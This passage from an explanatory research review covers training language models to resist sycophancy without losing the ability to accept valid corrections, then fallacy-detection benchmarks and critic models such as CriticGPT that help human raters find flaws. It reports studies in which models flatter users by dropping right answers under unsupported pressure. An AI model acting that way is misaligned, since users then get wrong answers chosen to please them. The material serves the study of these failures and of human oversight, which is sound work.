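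A second version trains the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. It makes the activations for the altered question match those for the plain one over the final words that the two prompts share. Three of the five models resisted wrong suggestions slightly better with this version than with the first, and the other two did slightly worse. DPO, which trained the model to prefer the reply to the plain question over the reply to the altered one, gave less predictable results. It was the best method for the smallest Gemma model, but it reduced how often Gemini avoided the wrong suggestion from 86.0% to 73.0%.

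The user was wrong in every training example and every sycophancy test, so these results cover only one column of the four-case table. A perfectly consistent model would give the same answer whatever the user suggested, even when the model was wrong and the user was right. The accuracy check can't detect this because its questions contain no user suggestions. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to ignore too much. Wei and colleagues' approach at least bases the training target on what is true, whereas a consistency target can be the model's own mistake.

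### Rewarding the reasoning behind an answer

Beigi and colleagues' own method, SMART, trains the model to reason before it responds to a user's claim or objection. It has three steps:

1. **Search.** The model writes many possible lines of reasoning, one step at a time. At each step, it branches on the most likely next tokens, taking as many as it needs to cover 90% of the probability. It therefore explores more branches when it is uncertain.
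2. **Score.** Each step earns a reward for reducing uncertainty about the answer. The complete line of reasoning earns another 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. **Train.** Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring lines of reasoning more likely.

The total reward is

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (H_{t-1} - H_t) + r_{\text{out}},$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's answer after step $t$, and $r_{\text{out}}$ is the reward for the final answer. If four answers are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. A step that rules out two of them leaves 1 bit and so earns 1, before the researchers rescale the rewards. Entropy also falls when a model becomes sure of a wrong answer, so the training still depends on $r_{\text{out}}$ to favour the truth.

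To test for over-correction, the researchers took 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly and added a user who tentatively suggested the right answer. The table shows how often the models accepted these corrections, alongside their accuracy when the user's claim is wrong. GRPO here rewards only the final answer.

| Method | Llama 2: correct despite wrong claim | Llama 2: accepted right answer | Mistral: correct despite wrong claim | Mistral: accepted right answer | Qwen2.5: correct despite wrong claim | Qwen2.5: accepted right answer |
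|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 4.2% | 75.2% | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Synthetic data | 20.1% | 35.2% | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 28.0% | 47.8% | 31.4% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 48.4% | 72.1% | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

The second measure, how often a model accepts valid corrections, also isn't enough on its own. The step-by-step prompt produced the highest acceptance rate on Llama 2, but with that prompt the model accepted almost everything, including wrong claims. With SMART, the model accepted about as many valid corrections and resisted far more wrong claims. When the user only asked whether a right answer was really right, SMART raised accuracy after the challenge from 12–18% to 50–60%, close to what the models scored with no challenge.

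The training reduced ordinary accuracy slightly. On MMLU, Llama 2 lost 2.3 points and Qwen2.5 lost 2.9, with smaller losses on school maths and coding.

The over-correction test doesn't include a plain untrained model for comparison, so it can't show whether SMART itself made the models accept more or fewer corrections. The nearest comparison is the step-by-step prompt, which also changes the model's behaviour. SMART's effect also seems to depend partly on the wording of its training examples. Rephrasing the challenge as "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect" lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 51.6% with the usual wording to 38.9%.

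### How training against pressure affects updating

In August 2026, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured yielding and updating separately, before and after training. The model first answers a question alone. If it is right, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. If it is wrong, it receives a reference note that supports the right answer. In one example, a model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of "Violin Concerto No. 1", reads a note about Max Bruch's concerto and changes its answer to Bruch. (Many composers wrote a first violin concerto, so a clarifying question might have been better still.)

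The questions came from four datasets: TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; PopQA, which covers obscure people and things; EX-FEVER, which contains claims to judge as true or false; and AQuA, which contains multiple-choice maths problems. Averaged over these, the untrained models gave up between 17% of their right answers (Qwen3 8B) and 74% (Llama 3.2 3B). Given a note, they corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers. When the user presented the same note as their own view, this fell to between 40% and 56%, which is surprising if the models simply defer to the user.

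Ma and colleagues then trained each model with DPO in three ways. Pressure training preferred replies that kept a right answer, evidence training preferred replies that accepted a note, and joint training used both sets of examples. These are the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

| Dataset and training | Yielding | Updating, plain note | Updating, user's note | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
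| TruthfulQA, pressure only | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 | +5.0 |
| TruthfulQA, joint | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 | 0.0 |
| PopQA, pressure only | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 | +7.8 |
| PopQA, joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| EX-FEVER, pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 | −7.1 |
| EX-FEVER, joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 | +2.6 |
| AQuA, pressure only | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 | −5.7 |
| AQuA, joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

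On EX-FEVER, pressure training reduced updating more than it reduced yielding. It would, by the formula above, improve the answers after a second message only if unsupported objections to right answers outnumbered plain notes against wrong ones by about 1.6 to 1. Evidence training could increase yielding as well as updating. On AQuA, it raised Llama 3.1's updating from plain notes by 15.0 points and its yielding by 11.7 points.

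Some of the updating lost on EX-FEVER after training may have been automatic switching rather than good judgement. The dataset has only two answers, true and false, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right. A model that switched whenever it received a second message would both yield and update 100% of the time. Before training, Llama 3.1 was fairly close to this, yielding 91% of the time and updating 80%. But updating also fell on AQuA, which has five options, so automatic switching can't explain the whole loss.

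Pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, updating became worse on at least one measure, counting even very small losses. The four combinations in which yielding increased all involved Qwen3, which had resisted pressure best before training. Joint training improved all three measures in nine of the 16 combinations, so the trade-off is common but not inevitable.

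Ma and colleagues found similar trade-offs with other methods. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone, which resembles Wei and colleagues' approach, reduced yielding in 13 combinations but worsened updating in nine of those. In one of them, Llama 3.1 on EX-FEVER, ordinary accuracy fell by 14 points. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations as it answers without changing its weights, also produced trade-offs.

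The test doesn't cover all four cases. Its unsupported claims are always wrong and its reference notes are always right, so a model could pass by trusting anything that looks like a reference and ignoring everything else. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test false or conflicting evidence. SMART's over-correction test has the opposite gap, since it offers right answers without any evidence.

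### Whether yielding and updating share a mechanism

If the same parts of a network make a model yield to pressure and update on evidence, a simple attempt to weaken one behaviour could easily weaken the other. Ma and colleagues looked for the neurons (single units in the network) that most affected each behaviour. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons for yielding were also in the top 50 for updating, depending on the model. Across all the datasets, the overlap ranged from 38% to 90%, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. Pressure and evidence also shifted the models' activations in similar directions.

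Both measurements compare a conversation that has a second message with one that doesn't. Some of the overlap might therefore come from the model reading a second message, whatever it says, and a comparison with randomly chosen neurons can't rule this out. Copying the selected activations into a run without the second message reproduced much of that message's effect, but Ma and colleagues note that this tests each behaviour separately.

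They also tried to separate the two by removing the part their steering directions shared. Of 36 settings on TruthfulQA, the number that improved updating on both measures without increasing yielding rose from five to ten. These gains are tiny. For Llama 3.1, the best setting works out to the model giving up five fewer of 53 right answers and correcting three more of 67 wrong answers when given a plain note.

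Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (October 2026) provide stronger evidence because they changed the network and then measured both sycophancy and acceptance of correction. Using examples in which Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave in to a user, they found the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to each model's replies. They set these to zero while protecting weights important for ordinary questions and instructions. Sycophancy fell, even with new questions and wording, and performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. But the models also accepted corrections from reliable sources less often, although the examples used to choose the weights contained no such corrections.

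Before the change, a correct assertion from a reliable source raised Llama's log-odds for the right answer by 6.14 on average, compared with 2.86 afterward. If Llama had initially given the right answer a 10% chance, these average increases would raise it to 98% before the change and 66% after it.

The researchers then chose 1,000 weights using only examples of updating from reliable sources. About a third of these had also been selected for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave 70–85% overlap, and a selection based on recalling facts gave far less. This suggests that the two behaviours share some weights, though most of the selected weights differ. The researchers also didn't try to protect useful updating when they chose which weights to change, so a more careful choice might do less damage.

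### Comparing models that resist users

Shapira and colleagues suggest that a model that defers to users is giving too much weight to one kind of information in its prompt. Preference training may explain this excess weight, but the models they tested also deferred to other sources. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 difficult multiple-choice questions. They added one sentence supporting a wrong answer and attributed that sentence to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

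Credible sources influenced the models much more than the user did. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer usually followed the source. The user still had somewhat more influence than an acquaintance who made the same unsupported claim.

The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The models adopted the user's mistake about as often in both cases, and separate checks showed that they had understood the instruction. This result is evidence against the idea that they agreed mainly to win the user's approval in that conversation. It doesn't rule out a habit learned from raters who preferred agreement.

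To compare deference with updating, Shapira and colleagues filled half of the set with questions that each model had previously answered wrongly, this time suggesting the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Across all four models and two small open ones, those that followed users less also followed credible sources less.

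These averages combine good and bad changes, so they don't show which model finished with more right answers. That depends on whether a model adopts more of the right suggestions than the wrong ones. A model that adopts both at the same rate finishes with 50% of its answers right, whether that rate is 21% or 98%, because its gains on one half equal its losses on the other. The averages do show that Sonnet distinguished more between the two kinds of source, with a gap of 20 points compared with six for Opus. Opus looks much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but part of its advantage seems to come from a general reluctance to change its answer.

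The correlation can't show that training against sycophancy caused this reluctance. Opus and Sonnet may differ in many other ways, and the sample is only six models. As Shapira and colleagues point out, a model that is more confident in its first answer would be harder for anyone to persuade.

They therefore also compared each model with itself, using prompts that discouraged deference to the user and, for the open models, steering. As the models adopted users' answers less often, they also adopted credible sources' answers less often, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones). This is better evidence of a trade-off, because the model's initial confidence stays the same.

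But neither of these fixes involved training, and the prompts mentioned only the user, so the models had no instruction to keep using information from better sources. Ma and colleagues' joint training included examples of corrections worth accepting, and it often improved both behaviours. Shapira and colleagues also expect that separating the two will take targeted training, which they haven't yet tried.

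## Training a model to recognise fallacies and write counter-arguments

A user who disputes an answer often gives a reason, and a model can object to the reason as well as to the conclusion. A fallacy is a mistake in reasoning from premises to a conclusion.

A formal fallacy is an argument whose form is invalid, whatever its subject. One example is affirming the consequent: "If it has rained, the ground is wet. The ground is wet, so it has rained." The conclusion doesn't follow, because sprinklers could have wet the ground. The general form, "if P then Q; Q; so P", is invalid because Q can be true when P is false.

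Whether an argument commits an informal fallacy depends on its content. The fallacy of false cause, for example, is treating two things that merely happened together as cause and effect. "I took zinc on Monday and my cold was gone by Friday, so the zinc cured it" is weak because colds usually clear up anyway. "I ate peanuts and my throat swelled within minutes, so the peanuts caused it" has the same form but may be a sensible inference.

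### Why annotators disagree

Labelling an informal fallacy requires judging what the writer meant and what the context makes plausible, and careful readers disagree. *CoCoLoFa* (2024), a dataset of news comments, describes two experts who disagreed about a comment containing the words "That's what democracy is about." One called it a fallacy, and the other thought it was a legitimate way of defining democracy. Definitions of fallacies also overlap and vary between datasets. Even when the researchers told writers which fallacy to commit, annotators sometimes identified a different one.

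Annotators agree more when the task is narrow. *MAFALDA* (2023), a benchmark for detecting fallacies, cites figures from earlier projects using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators who only had to spot personal attacks reached 0.79, compared with 0.515 in a project that covered several fallacies, one at a time.

For *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025), two experts marked 20 types of fallacy and discussed their labels over several rounds, correcting careless errors but keeping real differences of interpretation. Much of their disagreement remained, mostly about which words contained a fallacy rather than which type it was. A detector trained on a single "correct" label therefore partly learns one annotator's habits. *MAFALDA* deals with this by accepting several alternative labels for the same words.

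### Training and scoring a detector

The traditional method is to collect labelled passages and fine-tune a model to predict the labels. LOGIC, an influential dataset from 2022, has 2,449 examples of 13 types of fallacy, drawn mainly from student quizzes. It has no category for sound arguments, so a model trained on it alone learns which fallacy a passage contains but not whether it contains one.

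Researchers usually score detectors with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged passages that really contain a fallacy) and recall (the share of fallacies the detector finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

With several types of fallacy, macro F1 again gives rare ones as much weight as common ones.

Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, tried having a model argue with a passage before labelling it. Their example is "Annie must like Starbucks because all girls like Starbucks", which is a faulty generalisation. The method has four steps:

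1. A model writes a counter-argument (tastes vary, so Annie may not like it), an explanation of the reasoning and a statement of the speaker's goal.
2. It turns each of these into a question about the passage.
3. The classifier labels the passage three times, once with each question, and the method records how confident it was each time.
4. The classifier then sees all three questions, ranked by confidence, and chooses the final label.

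Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small older language model, on passages with one question attached and no ranking. The explanation questions worked best there. The table gives macro F1 on five datasets:

| Dataset | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, ranked questions | Best earlier fine-tuned model | RoBERTa, explanation question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIC | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
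| ARGOTARIO (dialogues) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| CLIMATE (news) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| COVID-19 (news and social media) | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| PROPAGANDA (news) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The ranked questions helped GPT-4 a great deal on three datasets, but the fine-tuned model did worse than earlier ones on two. The COVID-19 results are weak evidence either way, because the published accuracies are consistent with a test set of only 14 passages.

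Counter-arguments contributed least. With GPT-3.5, adding only the counter-argument question left macro F1 unchanged on LOGIC (0.25) and ARGOTARIO (0.41), whereas the explanation question raised the scores to 0.32 and 0.67. A counter-argument can also lead the classifier away from the flaw. One passage claims that droughts show no trend and that both cold snaps and heatwaves are down in the United States. The counter-argument question asked about regional differences and manipulated data, and GPT-4 changed its label from false cause, which the dataset counts as correct, to cherry-picking. (Cherry-picking seems at least as good a description, which is the annotators' problem again.)

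A prompted model wrote the counter-arguments, and only the final label was scored, so these results don't show that anyone trained a model to write good ones. The prompts also stated that the passage contained a fallacy, so the gains are mostly in naming a fallacy rather than deciding whether there is one. Later sections cover training models to argue against each other before a judge.

Other recent methods also don't change the model's weights. *Follow My Lead* (2025) broke the definition of each fallacy into yes-or-no steps, which improved classification by models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) uses patterns of argument that language models extracted from LOGIC, but acknowledges that LOGIC doesn't cover the full range of fallacies.

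### Finding fallacies in sound sentences

A useful detector must also avoid flagging sound arguments. In *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this with SmartyPat-Bench, a set of 502 posts from a Reddit forum for joke questions, such as "Why do meteors always land in craters?" They mixed these with 502 sound sentences of similar length from ordinary web pages. They generated more fallacies with a logic program that combined facts using a rule for each type of fallacy. A language model then put the results into plain English.

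All nine models caught almost all the fallacies but raised many false alarms, often by treating a minor or ambiguous detail as a flaw. For example, Claude 3.7 objected to the advice that beginners should start with a flat board, calling it an accident fallacy (applying a general rule too rigidly).

Reasoning before answering didn't help models detect fallacies. DeepSeek V3 and Grok-2, which don't reason first, had the highest F1 scores, and the reasoning models tended to raise more false alarms than those two. Similarly, reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash accept fewer true assumptions in the cancer experiments. However, reasoning models were generally better at naming the type of fallacy.

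False alarms could matter much more when fallacies are rare. Suppose a detector catches every fallacy but wrongly flags 30% of sound passages. On a test with equal numbers of each, 77% of its flags are right and its F1 is 0.87. If only one passage in 20 contains a fallacy, about 15% of the same detector's flags are right, and a user would receive more than five unwarranted objections for every warranted one.

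Models may raise fewer false alarms in conversation than in this test. Xu and colleagues suspect that models asked to look for fallacies assume there is one to find, and most users never ask them to look. The near-perfect detection may not carry over either, because a joke about meteors is probably easier to catch than a bad argument in a serious article. The nine models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones could behave differently.

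The models were also better at naming some fallacies than others. On the generated sentences, they included the right label for false cause 97% of the time on average, compared with 67% for affirming the consequent. Individual models' scores for affirming the consequent ranged from 0% for Llama 3.1 to 95% for Claude 3.7. The lower average is surprising because this fallacy has an exact logical form, but Xu and colleagues call it "improper transposition", and the unfamiliar name may have made the task harder.

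### Whether fallacy training improves reasoning

A model that learns why arguments fail might make fewer mistakes itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this with a controlled comparison in *Reason from Fallacy*. They had GPT-4 turn each of 67 simple statements, such as "Peter visited China last year", into 12 fallacies, which people then checked. In one, all Europeans are said to have been to China because Peter is European. They used these 804 fallacies to make 4,020 exercises, called LFUD. In some, the model decides whether a sentence contains a fallacy or picks the sentence that commits a given one. In others, it supplies the conclusion or premise that would complete a fallacy, or writes a corrected version.

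They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on the ordinary training data for four logic benchmarks, then repeated the training with LFUD or LOGIC added. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the ordinary data alone:

| Benchmark | LFUD added | LOGIC added |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 (reading and logic) | +1.7 | −2.2 |
| ReClor (reading and logic) | +3.3 | −0.2 |
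| TaxiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | +2.5 | −6.9 |
| FOLIO (formal deduction in plain English) | +6.1 | −0.6 |

Training on LFUD raised accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, while training on LOGIC lowered it in 14. Most of LOGIC's average loss on TaxiNLI comes from one model, Llama 2 13B, whose accuracy fell from 68.5% to 40.6%.

This is good evidence that some fallacy exercises can help small models with other logic problems, but weaker evidence that they help by teaching the models about fallacies. Unlike LOGIC, LFUD includes exercises on causes and corrections, puts most exercises in multiple-choice form and uses text written by a much stronger model. Any of these differences might help with a multiple-choice logic test. The four benchmarks are also similar to the training material, so the gains don't show that fallacy training makes a model more accurate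 on factual questions or in conversation.

Walker, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Logical Fallacies In Scientific Reasoning From Large Language Models*, propose a more general change to training, which they call dual inference. They argue that ordinary training teaches a model to continue from a premise to its usual consequence, but not to recognise when the consequence fails to follow. Their training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

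$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(Q_i \mid P_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \log\big(1 - p(Q_i \mid \neg P_i)\big),$$

where $P_i$ is a premise, $Q_i$ its consequence, $\neg P_i$ the denial of the premise and $\lambda$ the weight on the second part. The first part rewards the model for predicting the consequence after the premise. The second penalises it for predicting the same consequence after the premise's denial.

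The second part is risky because, in the rain example, it would lower the probability of wet ground whenever it hadn't rained, even if the sprinklers were on. Inferring "not Q" from "if P then Q" and "not P" is itself a formal fallacy, called denying the antecedent. Walker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the absence of a cause can still be useful evidence about probabilities. It can, but how useful it is depends on the other possible causes, which the formula leaves out. The paper also offers a proof that the loss separates the two probabilities, but the proof doesn't show that the separation is correct in a given case.

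The researchers haven't trained a model this way, so the proposal is untested. Their experiment only measured how often four existing models accept fallacies: GPT-2, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B. They took 100 medical and 100 environmental statements, such as that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer, and asked the models whether reversed and negated versions were correct. The models accepted the plain reversal, which affirms the consequent, between 41% and 71% of the time.

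However, the error counts are partly wrong. Walker and colleagues mark "not Q implies not P" as invalid, although it follows from "P implies Q". For example, if rain always wets the ground, dry ground means it hasn't rained. Models therefore lost marks for accepting this valid form.

Greater general ability alone doesn't seem to stop models from committing fallacies. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models on 383 problems designed to elicit mistakes that a theory of human reasoning predicts. According to this theory, people keep several possibilities in mind but discard some too early when new information seems to match one of them.

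In one example of the theory, the premises are that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack, and that Sally has a king. About 60% of people conclude that Mary has an ace, but Sally could have a king while John has the queen and someone else has the jack.

Models with higher Chatbot Arena scores were no more accurate on these problems overall, but a larger share of their errors matched the predicted human fallacies. The correlation was modest (0.36), and Richardson and colleagues make no claim about its cause. Reversing the order of the premises reduced these fallacies in many models, as it does in people.

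Walker and colleagues attribute the errors to a lack of training on denied premises, but the models in this study may have picked up human habits of reasoning along with other abilities. Neither experiment trained a model to avoid fallacies, so the results don't show which explanation is better. If the remaining errors resemble human ones, human raters may find them harder to notice and could even reward them during preference training.

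### Teaching people to spot fallacies

A model can also help users find the flaw in an argument themselves. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LFTutor, which questions a user who believes a fallacious argument. LFTutor runs on GPT-4o with a series of prompts and no extra training.

In one example, the user thinks a candidate is unsuitable because the candidate's friend was involved in scandals. LFTutor separates the claim (he is unsuitable) from the evidence (the scandals) and the assumption that connects them (a friend's conduct reflects on him). It then chooses whether to explain the flaw, ask for evidence, question the assumption or, if the user's argument is complete, refute it. A second model checks that the reply follows the chosen strategy, and the system keeps a list of disagreements so that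 users can't simply repeat an argument.

Twenty people debated with both LFTutor and a version of GPT-4o that had only a short instruction to act as a tutor. They rated LFTutor more helpful for understanding fallacies, at 4.15 out of 5 compared with 3.35. It also scored higher for asking for evidence (4.20 compared with 2.65) and for keeping its position (3.10 compared with 1.75). The difference in repetition wasn't statistically significant. These ratings describe how people felt about the tutor, and they can't show whether anyone became better at recognising fallacies in new arguments. (A later section covers experiments that measured users' decisions.)

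The tutor's score for keeping its position is also hard to interpret. The study used two passages from American presidential debates that the dataset labels as fallacious but participants had voted logically valid. Shi and colleagues count it as a fault if the tutor changes its position. Since experts often disagree about informal fallacies, some of the participants' objections may have been reasonable, and a good tutor would then have conceded.

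## Training critics that help people find errors

LFTutor is meant to help people see what is wrong with an argument. Other researchers have trained critics to help readers notice flaws in summaries and computer programs that they would otherwise have missed.

OpenAI became interested in critics because of preference training, where a rater who overlooks a flaw in a reply may reward it. Flaws also become harder to spot as models improve. A critic can help because people usually find it easier to check a specific complaint than to find the problem themselves. Someone might miss a fault in a long program, then confirm within a minute that line 212 divides by zero when a list is empty. But people also have to recognise when the critic's complaints are wrong.

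### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a passage about a quiet king who does every job himself ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The summary described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected this to a video game.

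The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples. Each model learned to write summaries, judge whether a summary had a flaw, write critiques and judge whether a critique was helpful. Because the same model did all four tasks, they expected its critiques to draw on all the knowledge available when it wrote the summary.

They then asked raters to list every flaw they could find in a set of summaries. Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt and edit. The assisted raters found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for raters working alone. Most of the additional flaws were minor.

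Raters who had help might have listed more flaws only because they accepted bad suggestions. To check this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and later judge the raters' critiques. Raters found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers considered 73% of the unassisted critiques and 71% of the assisted ones valid, so the additional critiques were about as reliable as the rest.

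This is good evidence that the model's critiques helped raters find flaws, but the task was fairly easy. Raters had instructions to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so some might have found the flaw by reading more. The model's critiques were also less helpful on average than human-written ones.

### Detecting a flaw without stating it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is poor and still write a critique that misses the reason. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by having a model write two summaries and choosing between them in two ways. One way was to keep the summary that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. The other was to have the model critique each summary, have a person judge whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and keep the summary with the less serious flaw.

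Choosing summaries by the model's ratings gave better results than choosing them by its critiques, even though a person helped with the second method. The ratings therefore seemed to contain information that the critiques left out. This gap stayed about the same as models became more capable. It also appeared in a logic puzzle, but critiques worked better than ratings on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

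Some of that missing information may not be about flaws. The researchers point out that a model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor, without knowing what is wrong with a particular summary. A critique that reported this would not be useful.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) turned to computer code and replaced imitation with RLHF. Their critic, CriticGPT, belongs to the GPT-4 family. It reads a request and the program written in response, then quotes lines from the program and comments on each. They trained and ran it as follows:

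1. **Insert.** Contractors edit a program written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, then describe the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also check that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly.
2. **Compare.** The same contractor ranks four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description. The contractor also rates whether each critique mentions the inserted bug, misses other serious problems, complains about trivial points or invents a problem.
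3. **Train.** OpenAI applies RLHF to the critic, using a reward model that learns to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
4. **Search.** When the critic is in use, the system forces it to start a new quotation, samples four continuations and keeps the best two. Four rounds of this produce 28 candidate critiques.

The search then chooses the candidate $c$ with the highest value of

$$r(c) + \lambda\,n(c),$$

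where $r(c)$ is the reward model's score, $n(c)$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each passage. A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which find more bugs but also contain more invented ones. OpenAI can change this setting without retraining the critic. The standard version comments on about four passages per program.

The contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of an ordinary program was better, but they agreed much more when the program had an inserted bug that they knew to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse.

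The drawback is that people choose which bugs to insert, and CriticGPT learned to leave out several kinds of error that they rarely inserted. Without the search step, it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs.

### What CriticGPT caught and invented

On inserted bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs than the contractors did. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. But they made fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

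The second test used natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already caught. Raters compared critiques without knowing who had written them:

| Critiques compared on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT and a contractor alone | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| A contractor with CriticGPT and a contractor alone | 60.4% |

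CriticGPT's lead over contractors was smaller here, perhaps partly because people had already found every bug in this set. These figures also measure which critique raters preferred, so they don't show how many more bugs anyone caught.

Contractors working alone invented the fewest problems, followed by contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique, then CriticGPT alone, then ordinary ChatGPT. The joint critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and much more complete than those contractors wrote alone. Contractors often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, so they probably helped mainly by removing the model's bad ones.

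In one published example, a program was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly identified that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir-private", would also pass. The same critique also flagged opening files for reading only as a possible source of vulnerabilities, although that was a reasonable choice. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated some issues in this program and that invented bugs were still quite common overall.

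CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on replies from ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where CriticGPT objected to a reply, a contractor who read the objection agreed that the reply had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" replies without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. Because the 24% covers only replies CriticGPT objected to, while the 6% covers "flawless" replies in general, the comparison shows that CriticGPT can direct people to suspicious replies, but not how much reading the critique helps.

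In the most direct test of human accuracy, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose the right one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search step, didn't help them significantly. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find one that worked but sampled only one critique of each, and they suspect that the critic had too little computation to find the bugs.

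To test the gap between detecting and stating a flaw, they also trained separate models to predict whether someone had inserted a bug. In the 10% of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The critics thus stated flaws that the detector had missed, the reverse of the result for summaries. How well a model seems to detect flaws apparently depends a good deal on how researchers train it to answer.

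OpenAI didn't test whether ratings made with CriticGPT's help produce a better assistant, because running the whole training process with and without the critic would have been expensive. The researchers warn that a critic could give many raters the same bias, which training might then reinforce.

### Precision, recall and the reader's time

As with fallacy detectors, a critic's precision is the share of its reported flaws that are real, and its recall is the share of real flaws that it reports. Suppose a program has five bugs. A cautious critic makes four comments, and three are right, so its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. A less cautious critic makes 20 comments, and four are right, so its precision is 20% and its recall is 80%. If each comment takes five minutes to check, the reader spends an extra 80 minutes with the second critic to find one more bug. That may be worthwhile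 for software that controls a pacemaker, but probably not for a script that renames photos. The reader may also believe a false comment and break working code.

McAleese and colleagues found that, across their models, those that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones. Despite this trade-off, training can improve both precision and recall. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search step scored higher on both than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale.

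The researchers don't yet know which balance would help raters most. OpenAI's short summary of the research, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, is less cautious than the paper and presents the search as a way to make critiques as helpful as possible for RLHF.

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) prompted existing models to check short programs that had all passed a set of visible tests, though some failed a second, hidden set. One reading by the main checking model caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings together caught 30.0%, counting any program flagged at least once, but also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Pooling 20 readings from three groups of models raised these figures to 48.2% and 36.0%, so false alarms rose slightly more than recall.

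This takes the reader a lot of extra work when most programs are correct. If 100 programs in 1,000 are defective, eight readings flag 30 defective programs and 144 correct ones, while twenty readings flag 48 defective programs and 324 correct ones. With twenty readings, the reader finds 18 more defective programs but has to examine 180 more correct ones.

Both measures depend on knowing which flaws are real. Of the 57 defective programs that the first three groups of models missed, two model raters judged that 44 failed on behaviour the instructions did not specify. In related studies of data and reported results, Dong read the flags on supposedly clean items and found that some identified real defects he had introduced by accident. A careless test can therefore count a valid criticism as an invented one. Dong's work is a single-author preprint, and these figures come from one checking system.

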